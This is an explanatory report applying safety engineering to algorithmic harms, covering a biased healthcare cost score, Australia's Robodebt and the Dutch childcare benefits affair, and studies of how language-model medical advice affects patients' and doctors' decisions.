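The product's design and the industry's tests both suggest that makers and buyers required the score to predict cost accurately. The developers trained the model on spending, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. The description of the product's purpose mentions need, but apparently without any standard of accuracy, so it is hard to give a yes-or-no answer about whether the score met that purpose.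 In the research team's experiment, the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5 percent of the chronic illnesses, so a cost score does find sick people, though fewer than an illness score would.

The fourth requirement is harder to dismiss, because the developers left race out of the model, which suggests that they wanted to treat Black and white patients alike. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of target hid it. Still, leaving race out only restricts the model's inputs, and nobody seems to have turned the wider aim of equal treatment into a testable requirement.

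The most defensible reading is that the cost model worked correctly and the specification was wrong for the job. If "systematic failure" includes bad specifications, the product did fail, but the remedy is the same under either reading. The reading does affect who should have caught the mistake. The hospital had to check whether cost was a good guide to need if Optum sold the product as a cost predictor, but Optum had to check if it sold the product as a way of finding needy patients.

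Engineers call checking software against its specification *verification*, and checking whether the specification suits the purpose *validation*. Kroll and colleagues stress that neither generally captures how a whole system will behave in use. Validation might not have helped here. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured stand-in for need and approved the model. Somebody had to compare the score with a different measure, separately for each group, to find the problem.

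### Later work on choosing a target

Researchers have since looked for ways to spot a bad target earlier. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person has committed, from those that people could measure but usually don't, such as detailed health needs. The care score was meant to predict health need, which is the second kind of target, so the obstacle to measuring it was mainly practical.

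*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure, AEquity, that compares how readily a model can learn from different groups' data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 when the target was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was chronic illness. A developer could use the measure to compare targets before deploying a model. Among low-risk patients, however, the values differed between the groups for every target tested.

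Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original case in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using artificial records that Obermeyer's team had generated from the real ones. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic illnesses. The average prediction was 1.35, close to the actual average of 1.36, but this hid errors in both directions. The score predicted 0.78 too few illnesses for the sickest third of patients and too many for everyone else.

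The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. More of them were in the sickest third (49 percent, compared with 33 percent of white patients), where the score was too low for both groups. Within that third, it also understated Black patients' illnesses by 0.61 more than white patients'. A model trained on illness had no detectable racial gap within any group of similar patients, although a small one remained overall. In the same comparison, a model trained on cost overstated women's illnesses relative to men's by 0.73, a gap the original study did not examine.

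Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect bias in the recorded outcome. They could find these errors only because the data included illness as well as cost. The same limit applies to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which proposes testing whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts a sensitive attribute such as race. If the records contain only a poor stand-in for the intended outcome, the test will use that instead.

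Predicting a diagnosis instead of cost is not always safe either. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that predict blocked heart arteries from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Only patients doctors choose to test get a definite diagnosis. If doctors test people with normal recordings only when something else worries them, a model trained on the tested patients can learn that a normal recording means higher risk.

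Sheth and colleagues question whether need is the right target. A comatose patient has great needs but can gain little from a care programme, while someone who has just started insulin may gain a lot. The researchers compared two groups of clinics in Washington State with 9,266 patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. One group ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. The other switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. This is a form of the prediction under intervention described in the previous section.

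The switch led to an estimated 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patients per month (95 percent confidence interval 72.0 to 113.0), with similar effects across racial groups. The result is promising, but the clinics were not randomly assigned, the comparison after the switch lasted only four months, and some of the researchers work for the company that ran the programme, which earns money when visits fall. The new ranking also applied only to the 30 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk of visits, so a sick person who rarely goes to hospital because care is hard to reach could still be left out.

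### Rules that look at inputs

American health regulation now covers scores like this one, but it focuses mostly on their inputs. A 2024 federal rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids hospitals and other covered organizations to discriminate through their use of these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to address the risk from those tools. The rule's definition of a decision support tool is broad enough to include software that assesses health or determines eligibility, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's explainer.

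The duty to identify tools would have covered the 2019 score because it used age and sex. But a hospital that looked for problems with those inputs could easily have missed a racial gap that came from the score's target. In a letter on the rule, HHS, the federal health department, suggests that organizations ask vendors about input variables and search the published research. A search would now find Obermeyer's study, but it would not help with a score that nobody has examined.

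A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they extended it to gender identity. The department's June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the one on decision-support tools, and states that the rest of the rule remains in force.

The California Attorney General's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Law to AI in Healthcare* addresses the problem more directly. It warns against using predictions from past claims to decide who gets care when this causes people with a history of poor access to lose services and people with good access to gain them. That describes the 2019 case almost exactly. Because the warning concerns the result, a hospital cannot address the warning just by showing that race was not an input.

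## Welfare systems that applied a bad rule: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, that calculated supposed benefit overpayments by averaging each person's yearly income. People learned of the calculation when the government demanded money from them, whereas patients whom the care score ranked too low probably never knew they had missed some extra help. In the same years, the Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check, and the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Robodebt's central rule was simple enough to apply by hand, and software was only one of several causes of the Dutch affair.

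### How Robodebt calculated a debt

People on Australian benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on the amount. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two figures. When the figures didn't match, an officer would ask the employer for the dates on which the person had earned the money, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate report.

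Robodebt dropped this check. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the department instead spread a person's yearly pay evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared each share with what she had reported for that fortnight. If the share was larger, the department inferred that she had under-reported and asked her to prove otherwise. If she didn't, it demanded the money back. The scheme covered years as far back as 2010–11, so she might need payslips that were five or six years old.

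### A false debt without an arithmetic error

Suppose a hypothetical benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports earning nothing in those fortnights, receives the full A$600 each time, and owes nothing.

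Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging gives:

income per fortnight = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

benefit due at that income = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200

supposed overpayment = 13 × (600 − 200) = A$5,200

The arithmetic is correct at every step. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight while on the benefit and hidden it, she would owe exactly A$5,200. Her tax record and her reports would look the same whether or not she had hidden income, so nobody could tell the difference by testing the program or checking its data for errors. Only the dates of her earnings could settle it, and officers used to ask employers for those dates.

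The rule is therefore reliable only for people with steady incomes. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University later analysed government data and found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable earnings (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*). Many were on benefits for only part of the year, like the woman in the example.

### What officials knew

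The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme began and why it lasted. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) condenses its findings. Averaging income was sometimes legal, and officers had done it occasionally before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other evidence that the income had been regular.

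In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts based on averaging alone might not be consistent with the legislation. That same year, Human Services compared averaged debts with ones its staff had calculated manually, and just over 95 percent differed. That figure doesn't show how large the errors were, but it should have been enough to stop the project until somebody found out.

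Social Services repeated its objection in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from the proposal. That March, a Cabinet committee approved a version which stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

In a later pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Officials defended averaging as a last resort, but with so few replies the department would usually use it. The department drafted a briefing on the pilot for its head but did not send it.

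The online system started in July 2016 and was drawing heavy public criticism by December. The department renamed the scheme and required an officer to take a manual step before averaging someone's income. This did not fix the problem, because an officer who has only the yearly total will also get A$5,200. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General had advised it that aspects of the practice were unlawful.

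### Harm, repayment and later proceedings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. She heard of families who received debt notices at Christmas and of people who killed themselves after the department had raised debts against them. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two such deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. This is strong evidence of severe distress, but it does not show how many deaths the debts caused.

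The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. In November 2020 it settled a class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The A$112 million included legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

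The claimants reopened the case in September 2024 because of what the Royal Commission had uncovered. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News reported about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to about A$3,800 each on average.

Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. The commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the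 minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to the commission were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

### Whether the program was correct

The program averaged incomes and compared them with reports, as Human Services had designed it to do. The online system had many ordinary defects at first, but these don't explain the false debts, because officers had already been producing debts by averaging for a year before it went live.

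Robodebt did not match what Cabinet approved. The ministers had read that the department would assess income as it always had, but it did not. Compliance with the law is also hard to exclude from the requirements, because an implied requirement counts if the system's makers held it, and nobody at Human Services claimed to be free to ignore the Act. Two of the officials who designed the scheme thought averaging complied with the Act, but they had misread a provision that allows it in specific circumstances.

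Robodebt is therefore a good example of software that calculated correctly as part of a scheme that broke requirements its makers acknowledged. An inspection of the program would have shown only that the calculations were correct.

### The Dutch risk score

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a government allowance for childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks eligibility afterwards, so parents who turn out not to qualify must pay it back. The fullest account of the tax authority's risk model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

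From 2013 the model estimated how likely each new or changed application was to be incorrect. The tax authority trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, to give each application a score between 0 and 1. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One employee said they checked the top 100 each month, while the tax authority said they in principle checked everything above 0.8. The stated purpose was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments later.

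The reviewer could hold back the payment and ask for documents, but could not see why the model had picked the case. If she had known that the distance looked odd, she could have asked about it. Similarly, the tax authority asked parents for more evidence but consistently refused to explain what was wrong or missing, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model can't be the only reason for these refusals, because the authority also refused to explain decisions its own staff had made.

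One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, but not enough on its own to flag an application. The surviving records show this indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority dated it to 2013. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, so it did not treat dual nationality as a risk. Press accounts often say that the office did, including DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

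Staff also used nationality without the model. In July 2013 somebody at the benefits office requested a monthly list of every applicant's nationality, to spot sudden increases that might indicate organized fraud. In two later investigations, staff followed up a tip by requesting details of all applicants of a particular nationality.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found both the indicator and these searches unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of second nationalities. Nationality can legitimately matter for the allowance, because a foreigner must live in the country lawfully to qualify. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it rated a fully entitled foreign parent as a higher risk than a Dutch one. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* of November 2021, the regulator imposed fines of €2.75 million. A later fine of €3.7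 million was for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The model had been out of use since July 2020, according to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

### Separating the model from the rules and the staff

The model influenced which parents came under suspicion, but the amount they had to repay depended on how the tax authority read the law. For years it treated the allowance as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs could lose the whole allowance. Suppose a parent receives €10,000 and cannot document €300 of her own share. She would repay a few hundred euros under a proportionate rule, but the full €10,000 under the strict one.

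| Decision | Who or what made it | Effect on parents |
|---|---|---|
| Which individual applications to check | Mostly the model | Delay and requests for documents, more often for foreigners |
| Which childcare providers to investigate | Fraud staff | Suspicion of many families at once |
| Whether the evidence was sufficient | Staff | Loss of the allowance |
| How much to recover | The law, as officials and judges read it | Debts far larger than the error |

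Some of the worst treatment probably began with fraud staff rather than the model. Half of the parents at a daycare centre in Almere lost their allowances, and almost all of them were of foreign origin, according to NL Times. This suggests that staff investigated the centre, because a model that scores applications one at a time would be unlikely to flag half the parents at one centre.

Replacing the model with a random draw would have ended its discrimination against foreigners, but parents would still have faced ruinous repayment demands. A proportionate recovery rule would have limited the harm from the model's discrimination mainly to delays and paperwork. The model and the rule could also have reinforced each other. If staff marked applications as incorrect because parents could not satisfy an unreasonable request, and those cases became training examples, the model would have learned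 to select similar parents.

The Dutch parliament's first inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that officials had misled parliament, and Mark Rutte's government resigned, according to an article submitted as testimony to the Maryland General Assembly. The second inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), faulted all three branches of government. According to BTW Media's summary, politicians pressed for tougher enforcement, the laws gave officials little discretion, officials treated signals as grounds for suspicion, and judges upheld the harsh results.

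### What failure analysis could have shown

An engineer who applied FMEA to Robodebt would have listed failures such as a mismatched tax record, a website outage or a lost letter. She would have seen that a lost letter could lead to a wrong debt, because someone who never hears about a discrepancy can't explain it, and the department then bills them for the averaged amount. But the natural remedy is a better address list, which doesn't help someone who receives the letter and can't find a payslip from 2011.

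A fault tree could have shown more if the engineer had started from "the department demands money that the person does not owe". She would have put "income was uneven" and "the person did not prove it" under an AND-gate. The first was close to certain, and about 60 percent of people in the pilot did not reply. More than half of the letters would therefore lead to a debt calculated from an unreliable figure. Some of those people would have owed something anyway, so this is not the share of debts that were entirely false. The calculation takes five minutes, but a team with orders to save money is more likely to start its tree from "the department fails to recover an overpayment".

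The Dutch tax authority removed the nationality indicator during routine maintenance. When it retrained the model in 2018, it found that the indicator no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. As long as the indicator predicted well, checking the model's performance gave nobody a reason to question its use.

### Appeals and complaints as safety feedback

Reports of near-collisions between aircraft helped reveal the flaw in the TCAS reversal logic. The many appeals, complaints and pieces of legal advice about Robodebt could have exposed its flaw in the same way. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal ruled in one case that averaging was unlawful because it was not sufficient evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal. It included the case in a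 summary that its chief lawyer had received by May, according to the Attorney-General's Department, but continued averaging for another two and a half years. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, numerous tribunal decisions struck the practice down.

A single ruling of this kind is usually better evidence about other cases than a single incident report. One delayed drug order is weak evidence of how often delays occur, but the department applied the same averaging rule to everyone. If the rule was unlawful for one person because an average is not enough to prove a debt, it was unlawful for everyone whose debt was based on an average alone. The tribunal, however, could correct only the debt it was reviewing.

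Counting complaints is less reliable, because it misses people who paid money they didn't owe without complaining. The department's statistics had the same defect. It reported that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent the error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the 80 percent could include people who never answered. The Philadelphia hospitals' drug alert had a similar problem, because a forgotten order counted as a success.

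Several bodies outside the department could have stopped the scheme, but they were not independent in the sense used in fault tree analysis. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. He had given substantial weight to an assurance from the head of Social Services, who had not looked into the legal position. Social Services officials had first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman and then sent it with a false explanation. The next minister for Human Services relied on the Ombudsman's report. The three apparent checks all depended on one department's account, so an error in that account could make all of them fail.

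Dutch complaints met a similar obstacle. When the data protection authority asked about nationality in 2017, the tax authority replied that it played no part in selecting parents for extra checks. The tax authority corrected this only in April 2019, six months after removing the nationality indicator.

Both countries, then, had the feedback but lacked an official who had to act on it and could halt the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for bringing important tribunal cases to senior officials, better ways for frontline staff to raise concerns, and a body to audit automated decisions. These measures would help officials who don't know about a problem, but only the audit body would do much about officials who know and would prefer not to know.

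### Law and management, or safety engineering

Many people would say that neither affair has much to do with safety engineering, and they have a strong case about Robodebt. Lawyers identified the central hazard before the scheme began, and the department's own test confirmed it. Officials left warnings out of the Cabinet papers, and they would probably have left out a hazard analysis too. Administrative law already requires a government to have evidence for a debt and gives people a right to appeal. On this view, the remedy is to enforce those duties and punish people who mislead investigators.

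Defining "safety" too broadly also carries a risk. If every unlawful decision counts as an accident, safety engineering expands to cover all of public administration, including how to keep officials honest, which engineers have no special knowledge of. Its methods would then lose what made them useful.

On the other hand, an accident in Leveson's sense need not involve physical injury. Roel Dobbe, who applies system safety to AI in the public sector, takes a similarly broad view. A family that loses €10,000 it was entitled to may suffer more than somebody who breaks an arm. The stronger reason for including these cases is that the harm came from a fixed rule, applied many thousands of times, whose effects somebody could have predicted from the rule and a few facts about the people subject to it. Hazard analysis is designed for such problems. It fits Robodebt's averaging and the Dutch recovery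 rule well, but not the decision to deceive an ombudsman.

Safety engineering could also have added a stopping condition, agreed in advance, which the lawyers' advice lacked. If Human Services had committed to suspend averaging when more than, say, 30 percent of people failed to reply, the pilot would have triggered the suspension in mid-2015. Officials could still have overridden it, but someone would have had to sign the decision.

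## Language-model advice: strong test scores and weaker decisions by users

Anyone could check whether Robodebt had applied its one-line averaging rule, but a *large language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no such rule to check. Developers train it on huge amounts of text until it can answer almost any question in ordinary language, including questions about health. In surveys, about one adult in six reported using chatbots for health information at least once a month, according to *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times article reprinted by CNA Lifestyle.

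Language models have passed medical licensing exams. In the first randomized study of its kind, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether the models help members of the public make better decisions. The study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

### The Oxford trial

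Doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Each gave a person's symptoms, habits and medical history. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain, most of them without medical training, and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mainly Google. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

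The results below come from Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report.

| | Relevant condition identified | Right action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people given a model did no better than the control group. Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, said in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". That may be true, but the comparison shows only that a model was no improvement on a search engine, not that people would have been safer without one.

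The two columns of the table show different problems. The models alone could nearly always name the condition, so almost all of the loss in the first column arose in the exchange between the model and the person. In the second column, the models alone chose the wrong action in about 44 cases out of 100, and people using them did so in at least 56. Most of the wrong decisions would probably have remained even if every participant had given the model the whole scenario and followed its advice. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, thought models make these errors because they learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and see much less of how doctors decide what is urgent.

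The trial therefore shows two kinds of problem. A model that misjudges urgency when given all the facts has made an ordinary mistake. The loss in the first column is closer to harm without failure, because the relevant knowledge was available but users' decisions did not reflect it.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations in detail. People often left out important details. One participant told the model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion. The participant had not said where the pain was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed the model to the right answer, gallstones. About half the mistakes seemed to start with the user leaving out information like this.

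Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants were given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told that person to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room. Sometimes a model mixed good and bad suggestions, and the participant couldn't tell them apart. Once a model gave an emergency number with too few digits to be a real telephone number.

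The invented telephone number is a plain error. The indigestion reply is harder to fault, because indigestion is a reasonable guess when the only known symptom is stomach pain. But a doctor would have asked where the pain was. Bean made this point when he questioned whether it was "really the user's responsibility to know which symptoms to highlight".

Taking the patient's history is a large part of diagnosis. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and hearing the patient's account matched the final diagnosis. Most medical tests of language models skip history-taking because the test writer has already selected the relevant facts.

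### How newer models compare

The trial has two obvious limitations. Its participants were not ill, and might have described real symptoms of their own differently, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out. The models it tested are also old. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had since retired its model in the study, and that its newer models answered health questions much better and were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. In June 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, did about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

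Outside researchers have also found good scores, though these depend a lot on how the test asks for an answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 60 short cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. With the original exam-style instructions, the models gave an acceptable answer 81.8 percent of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models reply freely, the figure was 78.7 percent. Both figures are well above the 56.3 percent at Oxford, but the cases were different, and for 24 of the 60, either of two neighbouring answers counted as right. Newer models are probably better at judging urgency, but these figures don't measure how much better.

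The 60 cases came from an earlier study, also in *Nature Medicine*, which reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical version of ChatGPT, underestimated 51.6 percent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that this figure rests on only four cases, each in 16 variants. ChatGPT Health underestimated one of the four in their basic versions. The six newer models underestimated 17 percent of these emergencies in the exam format and 50 percent in free text, but all the free-text answers scored as underestimates told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scorers counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no option between that and going to the emergency department immediately.

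The reverse also happened in a separate experiment about an asthma attack. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care in 25 attempts when it had to reply with a single letter, but recommended it in all 25 attempts when it could answer in its own words. A single test score can therefore overstate or understate how well a language model performs.

No patients took part in these tests. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues came a little closer to a real conversation by using four scripts in which a patient's first message sounds harmless. In one, a patient writes that he is throwing up and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that he has diabetes, has skipped his insulin and is breathing strangely, which suggests a dangerous complication called ketoacidosis. The researchers sent the scripts to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations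 of script and model, the model gave advice on home care in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions.

They then repeated the test with a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. Early home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 to none, and summaries rose from none to 10. But in the vomiting script, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply, although that question would have revealed the diabetes. Hua and colleagues call the work a demonstration, with one run per combination, and they don't count early advice as unsafe in itself. The results do show that the models could ask first but mostly didn't without the instruction. The software at the British chemical plant similarly lacked a requirement about the order of its two valves.

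### Clinicians who decided better with advice

Doctors have had more success than the public in some settings. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, a doctor first answered alone, then read an answer from a system called CORA, along with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

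Some of this gain could have come from looking at the question twice, but that probably contributed little, because all 110 corrected answers were in cases where CORA was right.

Expertise surely helps doctors use a model better than other people do, but the two experiments also differed in how the model got its information. At Oxford, participants had to choose what to type, while CORA received a complete written question, so the doctors could not leave anything out. Even so, the doctors did not get the full benefit. CORA was right in 87.5 percent of these cases (calculated from the published counts), about five points more than the doctors who had its help.

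Field evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda first added decision trees to its records software to remind staff of guidelines for common conditions. These worked very well for the conditions they covered, but staff still had trouble taking histories, making diagnoses and managing other patients. In February 2024 the company added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician asked, and it saw "some qualitative improvements" in care, which is weak evidence of benefit to patients. Chanda and colleagues describe mixed results in earlier research on doctors who reason with a language model's help.

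### The reviewer as a safety barrier

Hospitals and software companies often answer worries about wrong advice by pointing out that a professional checks it. Some medical-device rules even exempt software whose advice a professional can review. Suppose the software errs in 1 case in 100 and the reviewer misses 1 error in 10. If the two are independent, the probability that a wrong answer gets through is

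0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

However, the reviewer usually reads the advice before deciding. If a fluent, confident answer leads her to miss 6 errors in 10, the result is

0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000

Halving the software's error rate would still leave 3 in 1,000, three times the figure the hospital believed it had. The calculation for Überlingen was wrong in the same way, because it treated the controller's late order and a crew's refusal to follow TCAS as unrelated.

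These invented numbers are close to what Chanda and colleagues observed. In 48 cases, a doctor had the right answer and CORA then gave a wrong one. Doctors switched to a wrong answer in only 2 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The groups are small, and the convincing citations were not randomly assigned. A wrong answer that seems well supported may be a more plausible answer to a harder question, one the doctor was already unsure about. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the citations themselves changed doctors' minds. But citations are supposed to make checking easier, and these doctors had read them to judge whether they supported the answer.

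The published counts also allow a direct check on independence. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases.

| | Doctors' wrong answers in those 92 cases |
|---|---|
| Expected if the errors were independent | 27 |
| Before reading the advice | 44 |
| After reading the advice | 61 |

The first row applies the doctors' overall error rate of 29.2 percent. On the questions the software got wrong, they did much worse than that even before seeing any advice, because questions that are hard for software tend to be hard for doctors too. The advice then added as many errors again. Making reviewers answer before they see the advice, as some people recommend, doesn't remove either effect, since every doctor here had done so. A reviewer with information the software lacks, such as a biopsy result, would be a more independent barrier.

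All this concerns wrong advice, where the reviewer protects the patient from a software failure. Careful reviewing does little about correct advice that leads to harm. A pharmacist or doctor who checked the Philadelphia drug alert against its rule would have found nothing to correct. Correct advice can also go unused. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the doctor was wrong and CORA was right in 171 cases. The doctor did not adopt the right answer in 61 of them, which left as many wrong answers as the doctors gave after wrong advice.

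### What a general-purpose model is required to do

Each of Penda's decision trees encoded a guideline, which served as a specification that a tester could check the tree against. The company wanted a language model for the visits that no tree covered. The model is useful because it can respond to a wide range of visits, but nobody can write down the right reply to every possible visit, so most of the model's behaviour has no specification.

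OpenAI does have some requirements for ChatGPT Health. More than 260 doctors from 60 countries rated over 600,000 answers during its development, according to *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Russian news report. Their ratings affected when the product tells a user to see a doctor and how it handles potentially dangerous replies. An answer that keeps a patient with ketoacidosis at home is therefore a failure under the test for implied requirements, which looks at what the makers actually wanted. But OpenAI also says that the product is not for diagnosis and doesn't replace a doctor, so the company could equally say that a person who relied on it for a diagnosis was using it for a purpose it wasn't meant for.

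Without a stated standard, it is also unclear how often the model may be wrong. Choosing the right action 56.3 percent of the time would be unacceptable in an emergency telephone service, but nobody had set a minimum accuracy for this general-purpose model. It can be possible to say definitely whether the model worked correctly when it invented the telephone number, but not in the headache case.

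### Intent, safety and operating domains

Khlaaf would say that a complete specification still wouldn't make the model safe. Many AI researchers pursue *alignment*, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values or intentions. In her view, this is a kind of system requirement, the engineering term for a statement of what the people paying for a system need it to do. Safety engineers assume that the system meets its requirements and ask what harm it could still cause. An aligned model still needs that analysis, because it may be helpful in the way its makers intended and still tell a man with an undisclosed heart problem to try ginger tea.

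This dispute is partly about words. If the makers' intentions include "never discourage a patient from getting urgent care", an aligned model would also meet a safety requirement. But somebody has to think of that requirement first, and Khlaaf argues that asking what the makers want is a poor way to discover it.

She proposes that developers define an *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For AI, she describes the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which the system could cause harm (such as its training data or its interface), legally protected characteristics such as race, and assets such as data. Assessors work through the headings together, list hazards, rate each hazard by severity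 and likelihood, add safeguards, and then rate the hazards again. They must do this separately for every intended use.

The vomiting patient shows why an assessment should consider how the model is used. On Khlaaf's worksheet, the application would be human health, the user a frightened person without medical training, and the route a chat window. The hazard is that the model recommends home care before the user mentions the insulin. A compulsory question about illnesses and medicines would be one safeguard. If a hospital gives the same model to skin specialists, that hazard mostly disappears, but a wrong answer with a convincing citation becomes a serious hazard and needs a different safeguard. An assessment of the model in general could easily miss both hazards.

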